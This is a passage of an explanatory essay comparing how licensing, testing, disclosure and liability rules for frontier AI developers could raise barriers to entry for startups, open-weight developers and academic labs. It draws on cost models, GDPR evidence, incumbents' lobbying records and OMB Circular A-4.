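# Barriers to entry as a cost of frontier AI regulation: licensing, testing, disclosure and liability compared

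## The developers, the four kinds of rule and the market they would enter

Frontier AI regulation is law aimed at the developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models near the highest capability reached so far. It is meant to address large dangers, such as help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks, and models that escape their developer's control. Every proposal also requires developers to spend money or time, and the burden rarely falls on them evenly. A safety rule can unintentionally create a barrier to entry, which is a cost or delay that a new competitor must bear and that protects the firms already in the market.

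If two rules reduce the risk of a catastrophe by the same amount, but one leaves fewer firms able to compete, should that count against it, and by how much? Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces consumer-protection and competition law, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", as Baker Botts reported in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Anyone can make that charge against any rule, but whether it is justified depends on who the potential competitors are and how much competition there is to lose.

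### Who develops the models

An incumbent is a large company that already develops and sells frontier models. The clearest cases are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose budgets run to tens of billions of dollars. In February 2026, OpenAI raised $110 billion and Anthropic raised $30 billion, according to press reports cited in the essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026).

A startup is a young company trying to join them. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in its first funding round in 2025, a huge sum for a new company but less than a fiftieth of OpenAI's round. Startups at this level are also fragile. In early 2024 Microsoft hired much of the staff of one, Inflection AI. Bruegel noted in *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024) that some observers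 read the move as a way around merger rules.

Open-weight developers release their trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known example. It estimated that the training run for its V3 model, released in late 2024, cost just over $5 million. Critics replied that this figure leaves out the research needed to find such a cheap training method. Some open-weight developers are very large companies, including Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. They all face the same legal difficulty because they cannot recall a model or control what others do with it after release.

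An academic lab is a university or non-profit research group. Hardly any can pay for a frontier training run, and most study or alter models that others have trained. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington built their reasoning model s1 in early 2025 by further training one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which took under half an hour on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips. Buying those chips would cost roughly $480,000 at the price of about $30,000 each that Bruegel gave in 2024, but renting them for half an hour costs very little.

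Work of this kind depends on open weights. A researcher who uses a closed model through its owner's website or programming interface can usually do little more than send prompts and read the answers. She needs downloaded weights to examine the model's internal computations, change its parameters freely, remove its safety training to see how it behaves without it, or repeat an experiment after the company retires the model. A rule that never mentions universities could therefore still hurt them badly if it led companies to stop publishing weights.

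### What each kind of rule demands

The table defines each of the four options by what a developer must do and pairs it with a proposal before Congress. The proposals come from two law-firm surveys, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

| Rule | The developer's duty | A federal proposal close to it |
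|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Obtain permission before training or releasing a model | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: no release of superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a new agency exists |
| Testing and audits | Run tests for dangerous capabilities or admit outside auditors, sometimes with a standard to pass | Senator Maria Cantwell's framework: independent audits before release |
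| Disclosure | Publish safety information or report it to the government | FRONTIER Act: reports of AI incidents |
| Liability | Pay for harm that the model causes | CLAIM Act draft: a federal right to sue developers |

The licensing row fits least well, because the Sanders–Casar bill is primarily a ban and only implies a permission system. The National Law Review also mentions proposals for a federal charter for AI firms, modelled on bank charters, which would be closer to a true licence.

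Real bills mix these duties. The FRONTIER Act combines incident reports with independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated, described in Baker Botts's *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would require tests, public safety plans and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. Estimating the cost of each duty separately is still useful because the duties affect a developer at different times, since a licence delays the first sale while a damages award may come years after it, or never.

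### What federal law requires in December 2026

Federal law contains very little that is specific to frontier models. Congress has enacted none of the proposals in the table, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as lawyers at Cravath explained in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

The nearest thing to a federal testing scheme is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, directs the National Security Agency to decide which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, states that nothing in the part of the order that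 sets up this scheme authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Crowell & Moring summarised in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to review the findings. Baker Botts found no formal enforcement mechanism in the accord. On December 3 officials met the signers, which are SpaceX (the owner of xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire the auditor and form the internal team by the end of December, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers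 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Every signer is a very large company, so the accord raises no barrier to entry today. That could change if Congress made its terms law for all developers. Google can easily afford an external auditor, but a small developer may not be able to, and a university lab has no corporate board from which to form a committee.

General law still applies in the meantime. The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A new interagency body, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering how far existing liability law reaches and is due to report around the start of February. State laws set the working standard for compliance, and a later section covers their thresholds.

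New federal duties look more likely than they did a year ago, but not soon. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president keeps his veto until January 2029. Even the bipartisan FRONTIER Act is unsettled, because Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal rule and her Republican co-author has not signed on, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that another bipartisan bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems, was still in committee in late November.

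### The market without a new rule

Roughly four firms work at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Goldstein and Salib observe that all four have had a plausible claim to the world's best model in the past two to three years. If each held the lead during that period, the average stretch in the lead lasted at most about six to nine months, and less if any firm regained the lead.

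The open-weight developers follow them, with models that Goldstein and Salib say would have led the field six months earlier. That figure is rough, because the article they cite for it dates from November 2024, before DeepSeek-V3, and how models compare depends a great deal on the task. It is best read as a sign that the lag is probably months rather than years.

Frontier models are getting more expensive to train, while any given level of capability is getting cheaper to reach, which explains much of the disagreement about this market. OpenAI has said that GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, cost over $100 million to train, and outside guesses for GPT-5 run as high as about $1 billion. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was doubling every eight months. It has also estimated that better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of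 capability every eight months.

The two rates together give a rough estimate of what it costs to follow the leader. Six months after a $1 billion run, matching it would cost about $595 million, since 2 to the power −6/8 is 0.595. By then, the newest frontier run would cost about $1.68 billion. A developer who always stays six months behind therefore pays around 35% of what the leader is currently paying. The follower's cost also doubles every eight months, even though matching any given model gets cheaper over time.

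Settling for a slightly worse model saves more. Capability rises as a power law of training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), so the last few points of performance take the most compute. If doubling performance takes a thousand times the compute, a model that is 10% worse needs only about 35% as much. A developer willing to be both six months late and 10% worse would pay roughly an eighth of what the leader pays. For a $1.68 billion frontier run, that is around $200 million, which is within reach of a well-funded startup but far beyond an academic lab.

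DeepSeek did better than these trends predict. V3 arrived about 21 months after GPT-4, by which time a training cost that halves every eight months would have fallen from $100 million to about $16 million. DeepSeek reported a third of that, for a stronger model. One case with contested accounting is weak evidence, but it suggests that a skilled follower can cut costs by more than the trend implies.

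Followers also need chips and somewhere to run them. In 2024 Bruegel counted only a handful of companies with the infrastructure to train the largest models, essentially Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Nvidia. Meta was reportedly building one system with 350,000 Nvidia processors that would cost more than $10 billion. Startups gave big companies early use of their models in exchange for computing power, while competing with those companies' own models. The pattern has lasted, and Amazon and Nvidia were among the investors in OpenAI's 2026 round.

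Chinese open-weight developers' access to chips depends on American policy. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since halted deliveries of its H200 chip to China. Lau and colleagues report that in November the department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Congress is considering a permanent ban on sales of the most advanced chips to China. If such controls are effective, the open-weight lag could grow for reasons unrelated to safety rules.

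### Oligopoly or open race

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two could. The cost function C is then subadditive, meaning that C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂). An AI developer pays a large fixed cost F to train a model and a small cost c for each query it answers. One firm answering all Q queries spends F + cQ, while two firms spend 2F + cQ because each trains its own model. On this simple reading, AI is a natural monopoly. Bruegel called training costs the main barrier to entry and cited several economists who expected an oligopoly, a market that a few firms dominate.

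Goldstein and Salib answer that the size of F relative to demand is what matters. They sketch a market in which spending $1 billion on training and $5 billion on answering queries brings in over $10 billion in revenue. Subtracting the cost of queries leaves $5 billion, enough to pay for five separate $1 billion training runs. If training cost $2.5 billion, the market would support only two firms. The sketch is generous about the number of firms, because it leaves out salaries and failed experiments and assumes that five rivals would not undercut one another's prices. The frontier companies currently lose money, which Goldstein and Salib attribute to heavy investment in research and growth.

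The dispute therefore depends largely on whether revenue can grow as fast as training costs. Bruegel extrapolated the cost trend to a trillion-dollar computing centre, which governments and all but the largest firms could not afford. Revenue has also grown very fast. Forecasts put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion, and by early March 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $25 billion. If the 2025 total is close to the annualised rate in the middle of that year, revenue nearly doubled in eight months, about as fast as Epoch estimated training costs were rising. But OpenAI is only one company, and the most successful one, so its growth is weak evidence about whether a newcomer could earn enough to keep up.

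User data might also entrench the leaders, because more users yield more data, which improves the models and attracts still more users. Goldstein and Salib think this loop has weakened. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever reasoning succeeded. Well-built practice problems matter more for this than large numbers of chat logs. The argument is persuasive about data, but it doesn't apply to the advantage Bruegel saw in distribution, where Microsoft and Google can put a model into software that people already use.

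Part of the disagreement is about how to define the market. Goldstein and Salib look only at models, and they concede that this leaves out arguments about companies that also own chips and cloud services. They regard the chip and cloud markets as considerably more concentrated. Bruegel followed the whole chain from chips to end users. Both can be right, because model developers may compete fiercely while all renting computing power from the same few companies. Bruegel also wrote before DeepSeek-V3 and before reasoning models became dominant, and its claim that costs shut out smaller developers has held up less well than its claim that they depend on big technology companies for computing power.

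Goldstein and Salib are not worried that only four firms are at the front. They even think a little market power there is useful as a reward for innovation, because followers arrive within months and compete the profits away. Their argument depends on those followers, so the more convincing a regulator finds it, the more harm a badly designed rule could do. A rule that delayed each follower's model by six months, but not the leader's, would double the time a frontier firm has to itself. On Bruegel's bleaker view, the frontier was closing anyway, so the same rule would remove less competition there, though it could still drive out the smaller developers that depend on business the leaders leave.

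## How one rule can cost an entrant more than an incumbent

A rule that applies equally to every developer can still act as a barrier to entry. Whether economists would call it one depends on which of two definitions they use. Joe Bain, who wrote the first thorough study of the subject in the 1950s, defined a barrier as the extent to which established firms can keep prices above the lowest achievable average cost over the long run without drawing in new competitors. George Stigler defined it as a cost that a newcomer must bear but firms already in the industry do not.

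If a duty to file safety reports costs each developer $2 million, Stigler would not call it a barrier, because Google has to file reports too. Bain would call it one if the cost kept out a startup that would have forced prices down. If the law exempts models already on sale, both definitions apply, since only new models incur the cost. A one-off licence is harder to classify because incumbents may have paid for theirs years ago. CentroCompetencia, a competition-law centre, notes a debate over whether Stigler meant costs that incumbents do not pay now or only costs that they never paid.

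Bain's definition is more useful to a regulator who wants to know what will happen to prices. Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, shows why with a small model. The quantity demanded at price P is 1 − P. Serving customers costs nothing, one incumbent is already in the market, and each entrant must spend Fₑ, which it can never recover. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given. N entrants can profit as long as Fₑ < 1/(N + 2)². The incumbent's past spending does not appear in the formula.

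Suppose entry costs 0.030. Three entrants can survive beside the incumbent, and the price settles at 0.20. A compliance cost of 0.012 for every firm, including the incumbent, raises the cost of entry to 0.042. The third entrant would now lose money, and with only three firms left the price rises to 0.25. With a compliance cost of 0.005, all three entrants could still have covered their costs, and the price would have stayed at 0.20. Because competition is lost in steps, a regulator cannot judge from the size of a compliance cost alone whether it will reduce competition.

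Consumers are about 12% worse off in this example. Society as a whole loses less than half as much, even counting the compliance spending, because the missing firm no longer spends 0.030 repeating what its rivals have already built. Schmalensee points out that markets of this kind can attract more firms than would maximise the sum of consumers' gains and companies' profits. But the model leaves out innovation, which is one of the main reasons to want another AI developer.

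The cost must also be sunk, meaning that a firm cannot recover it by leaving the market. A startup that could resell its compliance work would risk little by entering. Most spending on safety work is sunk, because a test report on one model is worth almost nothing to the owner of another.

### The decision to enter

A developer will train a new model if it expects to earn more than it spends. With regulation, the condition is:

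p × V ÷ (1 + r)ᴰ > K + F

V is the profit the model would earn after launch, before subtracting the cost of creating it. p is the probability that the developer is allowed to sell the model, D is the delay before launch in years, and r is the yearly return that investors require. K is the cost of training and F is the fixed compliance cost. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) applies a simpler version of this idea to phone apps, in which a law raises the cost of development and lowers expected revenue, so some apps are no longer worth launching.

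The most familiar problem is F. Here is what a $2 million compliance cost means for four projects, using the previous section's training cost estimates where available.

| Project | Training cost | $2 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run | $1 billion | 0.2% |
| Model six months late and 10% worse | about $200 million | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, as reported | about $5 million | about 40% |
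| Fine-tuning project (further training of an existing model) | $200,000 | 1,000% |

The same duty costs a negligible share of the budget in the first row and ten times the whole budget in the last. The most important question about a fixed cost is therefore whom the rule covers. A law that applies only to training runs above $100 million would exempt everyone in the bottom two rows, while one that treats everyone who modifies a powerful model as a developer could end most university work on modifying such models.

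The table still overstates the danger for commercial developers and understates it for academic ones. A company gives up only if F is larger than the profit it expected to make. If a startup expects to earn $240 million from a model that costs $200 million, its expected profit is $40 million, and an F of $2 million will not stop it. An academic lab usually expects no revenue. Its spending is limited by its grant, and it cannot recover an overrun from future sales.

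Delay can cost a startup far more than paperwork. Suppose its investors want a 15% annual return. Waiting six months cuts the present value of its $240 million to about $224 million, a loss eight times the compliance cost. This assumes the model sells just as well after the delay, and the loss is larger if it doesn't. Suppose the model would have earned its income evenly over two years, and rivals will make it obsolete on the same date even if its release is delayed. A six-month wait then removes a quarter of its income, leaving $180 million. Since the model costs $200 million to train, the startup would not begin the project.

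An incumbent's new model loses value in the same way, but the company can still sell last year's model while it waits. A startup has no earlier model to sell, so if it spends $5 million a month on staff and chips, it must raise another $30 million to survive the same six months. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the White House budget office that reviews significant federal rules, notes in its *Guidance on Accounting for Competition Effects When Developing and Analyzing Regulatory Actions* (2023) that the time and complexity of getting a licence, as well as its price, can keep out new or smaller firms.

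Nobody can be sure in advance how a regulator will interpret a new law, and this uncertainty lowers p, the chance of approval, in the condition above. The same startup needs at least an 84% chance of approval before a $200 million run makes sense, since 202 ÷ 240 is 0.84. A large company training several models can absorb the loss from one refusal, while a startup's survival may depend on a single decision.

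Penalties can add to an entrant's risk. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, the maximum fine is 4% of a company's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. That is 4% of a year's revenue for a company with €100 billion in annual revenue, but four years' revenue for one with €5 million. Regulators would rarely impose the maximum on so small a firm, but its investors have to consider the possibility.

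Uncertainty also affects customers. A hospital or bank that fears legal trouble may prefer a supplier with a large compliance department, even if a startup's product is equally good and lawful. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) suggests that something similar happened among suppliers of web technology.

Safety work also needs specialists who are hard to find, since few people can design a good test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If a team of these specialists costs $5 million a year, an incumbent releasing five models a year pays $1 million per model, while a startup releasing one pays $5 million. The startup must also recruit its team when every other newly regulated company is trying to do the same. Large firms in other industries do gain from such specialisation. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory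 Compliance in the United States*, found that large firms rely more on dedicated compliance specialists than small and mid-sized firms do.

Some developers can't meet certain duties, however much they spend, because of their business model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor its users, but an open-weight developer loses control of its model on release, so a duty to monitor every user is in effect a ban on releasing weights. OIRA's guidance recommends requiring a result instead of a method where possible, since a firm may reach the same result in another way. That would help an open-weight developer who could show that its model was safe without monitoring. If only monitoring could make the model safe, the developer still couldn't comply, and regulators would have to decide whether the risk justifies losing open weights.

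### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Rules for frontier models are too recent to have produced much evidence about entry. Economists have studied the GDPR much more closely. It took effect in May 2018, restricted what companies could do with personal data, and applied to small and large companies alike.

Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect. The number of new apps fell by 47%.

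The apps that disappeared made up about a third of the store but only around 3% of usage. The apps that never appeared were a more serious loss. Developers could not tell beforehand which apps would succeed, so the higher cost discouraged promising apps as well as weak ones. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as new apps overall. From this, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the value they got from the app market, not counting any gain in privacy.

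The law's effect is hard to isolate because it is difficult to find developers the law did not affect. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 38% and 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. The law covers any developer who handles Europeans' data, so it could have caused the losses both inside and outside the EU, but some other worldwide cause could have too.

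Other details suggest that the law was a cause. The number of new apps also fell by half in Apple's store, so a purge by Google can't explain the whole decline. Within one quarter, 30% of apps that asked for sensitive permissions had gone, compared with 16% of apps that asked for none. Such a sudden wave of exits is hard to explain without the GDPR. The 32% figure is much less certain, because it depends on a model of what users would have chosen and assumes that the missing apps were a random sample of all apps.

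The study also included a survey of 650 German app developers who were still in business. Administrative burden was the most common complaint, at 85%, and 36% said they did not know the details of the law. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. Of those who relied on advertising, 38% reported lower revenue, while apps that earned money from in-app purchases were less likely to disappear.

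Little of this applies directly to companies training frontier models. A lawyer's bill can exceed the expected revenue of a cheap app, but it wouldn't decide whether a company goes ahead with a $1 billion training run. The GDPR also cut revenue by limiting the use of data, which a duty to test models would not do. The evidence is more relevant to small developers who adapt existing models, if a law covers them. The finding that success is hard to predict applies more widely. Few people would have predicted that DeepSeek would unsettle the American laboratories, and a regulator can't exempt only the entrants that will turn out to matter.

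Venture funding offers a better comparison group. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares technology ventures in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world. After the GDPR took effect, EU ventures made fewer deals and raised less money than the comparison groups. The decline was sharpest for ventures that were newer, dealt in data, or sold to consumers. The effect was much smaller between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018, which makes a gradual European decline a less likely explanation.

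The size of the drop is less clear than its direction. DCI's *Analysis GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth*, a press release about a report by Wagman and Jia, gives 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*, which covers the journal article, gives a 36% fall in investment. These figures may reflect different measures over different periods. If both of the press release's figures applied to the same group of ventures, total funding would have fallen by about half.

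Any such comparison may also overstate the harm. European startups depend on American investors to make up for a shortage of capital at home, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. If an American fund moved $10 million from a startup in Berlin to one in Boston, the gap between them would widen by $20 million, although Europe would have lost only $10 million. That loss would still matter to a country worried about losing its AI industry.

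A fall in entry does not necessarily make the remaining market more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration directly by recording which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 websites with advertising, web hosting, visitor statistics and similar services. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers and had been more likely to keep the big ones. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mainly because Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew.

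By the end of 2018 both figures had returned to where they started. An effect remained only in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, where websites still used 6% fewer suppliers than before and concentration was still 6.3% higher.

The recovery may have happened because websites overreacted to a deadline and then learned what the law required, in which case the harm to competition was mostly temporary. Or websites may have noticed that nobody was enforcing the law. The evidence favours the second explanation, because European regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020, and the one category they did keep criticising stayed more concentrated. Web suppliers had also been growing for years, so even after returning to its old level, the market may have been smaller than it would otherwise have been. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group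 to check this against, and they did not observe prices.

The websites were business customers choosing among suppliers under an unfamiliar law, and many of them kept the well-known ones. Companies buying access to AI models might do the same, but only if a rule made them responsible for their suppliers, as the GDPR did for websites. A duty that falls only on the developer gives customers less reason to worry about which supplier they choose.

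### Compliance cost does not fall steadily with size

Trebbi and colleagues found that the smallest American firms do not always spend the largest share of their money on compliance, as they would if all compliance costs were fixed. They used descriptions of 19,636 work tasks to judge how far each one involved regulation, then combined the results with wage records from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on complying with rules. The average was 1.3% on a strict definition and 3.3% on a broad one that included taxes.

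The share rises with size until a firm has about 500 employees, then falls. Mid-sized firms spend a share about 47% higher than the smallest firms and 18% higher than the largest. The largest firms therefore spend a share about 25% higher than the smallest, the opposite of what we would expect if the burden simply shrank as firms grew.

Exemptions seem to explain the rising half of the curve. Many American rules apply only to firms above a certain size, so a small firm avoids them and becomes subject to more of them as it grows. Fixed costs and specialisation help explain the falling half. Trebbi and colleagues also checked whether inspectors left small firms alone, and found no evidence that this played a sizable role.

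An AI startup may be in the worst position on this curve, or the curve may not apply to it at all. Exemptions based on headcount would protect a 100-person company, but frontier AI laws usually define the models they cover by training compute, and 100 people with enough money can train a very large model. Such a company could have the same duties as a much larger one, with far fewer staff to carry them out. Wages are also a poor basis for comparison when a developer spends most of its money on chips.

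The data are also limited to existing firms and their staff, so they miss any startup that looked at the rules and never opened. They leave out the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which Trebbi and colleagues acknowledge may be a substantial barrier, and investments that firms gave up because of legal risk. The study is therefore good evidence that exemptions can relieve small firms, but much weaker evidence that regulation does not affect entry.

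### Do incumbents want regulation?

In the worked example above, the compliance cost drove out one entrant and raised the price from 0.20 to 0.25. The incumbent's profit before the rule was 0.040. Afterwards it earned 0.0625 from sales and paid 0.012 to comply, leaving 0.0505, about 26% more than before, even though it had to obey the rule in full. The smaller compliance cost of 0.005 drove out no one, so the incumbent would have lost 0.005. An incumbent that cared only about profit would therefore oppose mild rules but support harsh ones that removed a rival.

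Steven Salop and David Scheffman made the general argument in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A dominant firm can gain from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure also raises its rivals' costs enough that the market price rises by more than the firm's costs do. It can gain even if its rivals stay in business, because their higher costs lead them to sell less and charge more. This is also safer than a price war, in which the firm loses money now in the hope of recovering it later.

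Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, also from 1983, describes how such rules get passed. Its example is laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because a ban on legal sales was good for their business. Politicians could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists.

Critics of AI regulation say that established AI companies are now shaping rules that disadvantage smaller competitors. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Chilson (2025) relied on Stigler's theory that established companies use political influence to obtain rules that keep competitors out. He argued that the Biden administration had drawn the biggest AI companies into setting informal standards that would have put smaller ones at a disadvantage. R Street Institute's *The political economy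 of artificial intelligence* repeats the analyst Adam Thierer's claim that AI incumbents often write the rules they face. Chilson advocates light regulation, and a general theory of regulation can't establish what these particular companies wanted. Their public record is more mixed than the theory suggests.

The critics' best example is from May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency to license the most capable models. In the same hearing, he said the rules should not hold back small companies, open-source developers or researchers.

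The next year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and outside audits for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and startup investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against it. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, and many safety researchers supported it. Anthropic obtained amendments and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill.

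In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a lighter California bill that requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to let developers comply with federal or European rules instead. Newsom signed SB 53. Another California proposal, SB 813, would have let private bodies certify developers as safe and given them some protection in lawsuits. Its main early promoter was Fathom, a non-profit, rather than a frontier company. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal bill.

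Three of the largest AI companies fought SB 1047, but this is only weak evidence that they had no common plan to exclude rivals. Because of its $100 million threshold, the bill would have applied mostly to the incumbents themselves. A purely selfish company would have opposed it, and so might one that sincerely thought it was bad policy.

OpenAI asked for a federal licence, resisted two state bills, and then asked for national rules again. These positions are consistent if it wants to deal with one regulator instead of fifty, which may be the simplest explanation. A single regulator would also help entrants, who are less able to afford lawyers for fifty sets of rules. OIRA's guidance similarly says that a single federal standard lets more firms sell across the country when it replaces conflicting state standards. If the federal standard is also weaker, however, OpenAI gains in a way that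 has nothing to do with entrants.

One reply to the critics is that people who run AI companies may believe what they say about the danger. Someone who feared that a careless rival could cause a catastrophe would ask for binding rules on everyone, but so would someone who wanted to be rid of the rival, and the same person may have both motives. Yandle's story doesn't help us tell these motives apart. The Baptists in it were sincere, and the bootleggers' support was no evidence that the Baptists were wrong about drink.

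Better evidence of a company's motives would come from proposals that a company worried about risk should welcome and one that wants to exclude rivals should quietly resist. Government-funded shared testing facilities are an example, because they would keep the safety benefit of testing and lower its cost to entrants. The amendments a company seeks, especially in private, would show whether it uses its influence to improve safety or to extend a rule to competitors who pose little danger. It would also help to know whether a company supports duties that cost it more than they cost its rivals. Investors' reactions could be useful too, because a law that shuts out competitors should raise the value of the companies it protects, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no long record of public share prices to study.

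By these standards, Altman's request to spare small developers counts a little in his favour, but it would count for more if it had covered companies that could soon take his customers. Exempting a university lab costs OpenAI nothing, but exempting a startup with a $200 million model six months behind OpenAI's might cost it a lot of money. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is also hard to interpret, because the company already published much of what the law requires. It may have supported the law because it already believed in publishing this information, or because it knew the law would cost it less than it would cost its rivals.

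## How Circular A-4 counts a loss of competition

A federal agency would normally have to estimate the costs and benefits of a rule on frontier models before issuing it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how in Circular A-4. Under its method, the harm from losing an entrant can appear as a cost, as a transfer from customers to companies, or only as a description without a number.

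The version of Circular A-4 in force dates from September 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, but President Trump's Executive Order 14192 of January 31, 2025 directed OMB to reinstate it, and OMB did so in February. A marked-up copy of the draft revision, OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), shows the 2003 wording beside the proposed changes.

The Circular applies to rules that agencies write, not to laws that Congress passes. If Congress required a licence, the agency would mainly analyse the choices Congress had left open, such as how long a review may take. It would be too late to consider liability instead. Independent commissions such as the FTC were largely outside this system until Executive Order 14215 brought their significant rules under OIRA review in 2025. OMB's interim guidance on the change is in the White House list of memoranda for April 2025.

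### What the 2003 text asks of a rule that limits entry

Under the Circular, the problems that can justify regulation include market power, poor information and externalities (harms or benefits to people outside a transaction). Government can also create market power, for example by shutting out cheap imports, and OMB states that, in general, "regulations that increase market power for selected entities should be avoided."

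Circular A-4 makes an exception for natural monopolies such as local gas distribution, where the government may accept one supplier and control its prices. OMB warns that new technology can make such a market competitive. A regulator who decided in 2023 that only two or three companies could ever afford to build an AI model as good as GPT-4 would have been proved wrong within two years.

The strongest language comes under the heading "The Presumption Against Economic Regulation". An agency faces "a particularly demanding burden of proof" if it wants to impose any of these:

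- price controls in competitive markets
- production or sales quotas in competitive markets
- uniform quality standards, if voluntary standards or warnings to buyers and users would deal with the problem adequately
- controls on entry into employment or production, except "where indispensable to protect health and safety" or to manage a shared resource such as fisheries or airwaves

OMB's example of the health-and-safety exception is the tests that commercial pilots must take.

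A licence to train or release a frontier model is a control on entry into production. An agency would presumably defend it as a health-and-safety measure, but "indispensable" is a demanding standard. Suppose a licence would prevent 90% of some harm and mandatory testing without a licence would prevent 88%. The licence would be slightly safer but hard to call indispensable. If testing alone would prevent only 30%, because developers could ignore bad results until the government sued them, the agency would have a much better case.

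Testing against a required standard comes closest to the item on uniform quality standards. The agency could answer that warnings would be inadequate. A warning that a model can help design a virus protects careful buyers, but it doesn't protect the public from malicious buyers and may even help them choose a model.

The Circular is more favourable to disclosure and liability. When the problem is that buyers lack information, OMB often prefers informational remedies and tells agencies to consider the least intrusive one that would work. It also tells them to consider product liability lawsuits before federal regulation, and it lists changes in liability and compulsory insurance among the market-based approaches worth exploring. These preferences affect how much an agency must prove but do not put a dollar value on lost competition. A licence could still have the highest net benefits if the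 danger were large enough.

The presumption reflects American experience with other industries. The *Economic Report of the President* (2003) credited deregulation of airlines, railroads and trucking with lower prices and more innovation, and argued that government controls on prices or profits can protect favoured companies from competition. The airline case is limited evidence against AI regulation, because Congress stopped the government from choosing which airlines could fly which routes but still required the Federal Aviation Administration to certify that airlines were safe. A frontier AI licence would resemble safety certification in its purpose, though it could have some of the economic effects of route controls.

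The Biden administration appears to have softened this part of the Circular. After OMB published its draft, Crews (2023), in *OMB Circular A-4 Leaves Out Most of the Regulatory Costberg*, asked it to restore the presumption. The Regulatory Group, a training firm, lists only "A Note Regarding Certain Types of Economic Regulation" under the heading for alternatives in its outline, *Circular A-4*. The return to the 2003 text therefore made licensing harder to justify, at least on paper.

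### Different rules for different-sized firms

The 2003 Circular also tells agencies to consider separate requirements for large and small firms. OMB recognises that small firms may find compliance more costly when it involves large fixed costs. But OMB considers it inefficient to put a heavier burden on some firms solely because they can afford it, since the most productive firms could pay more than the damage they cause justifies.

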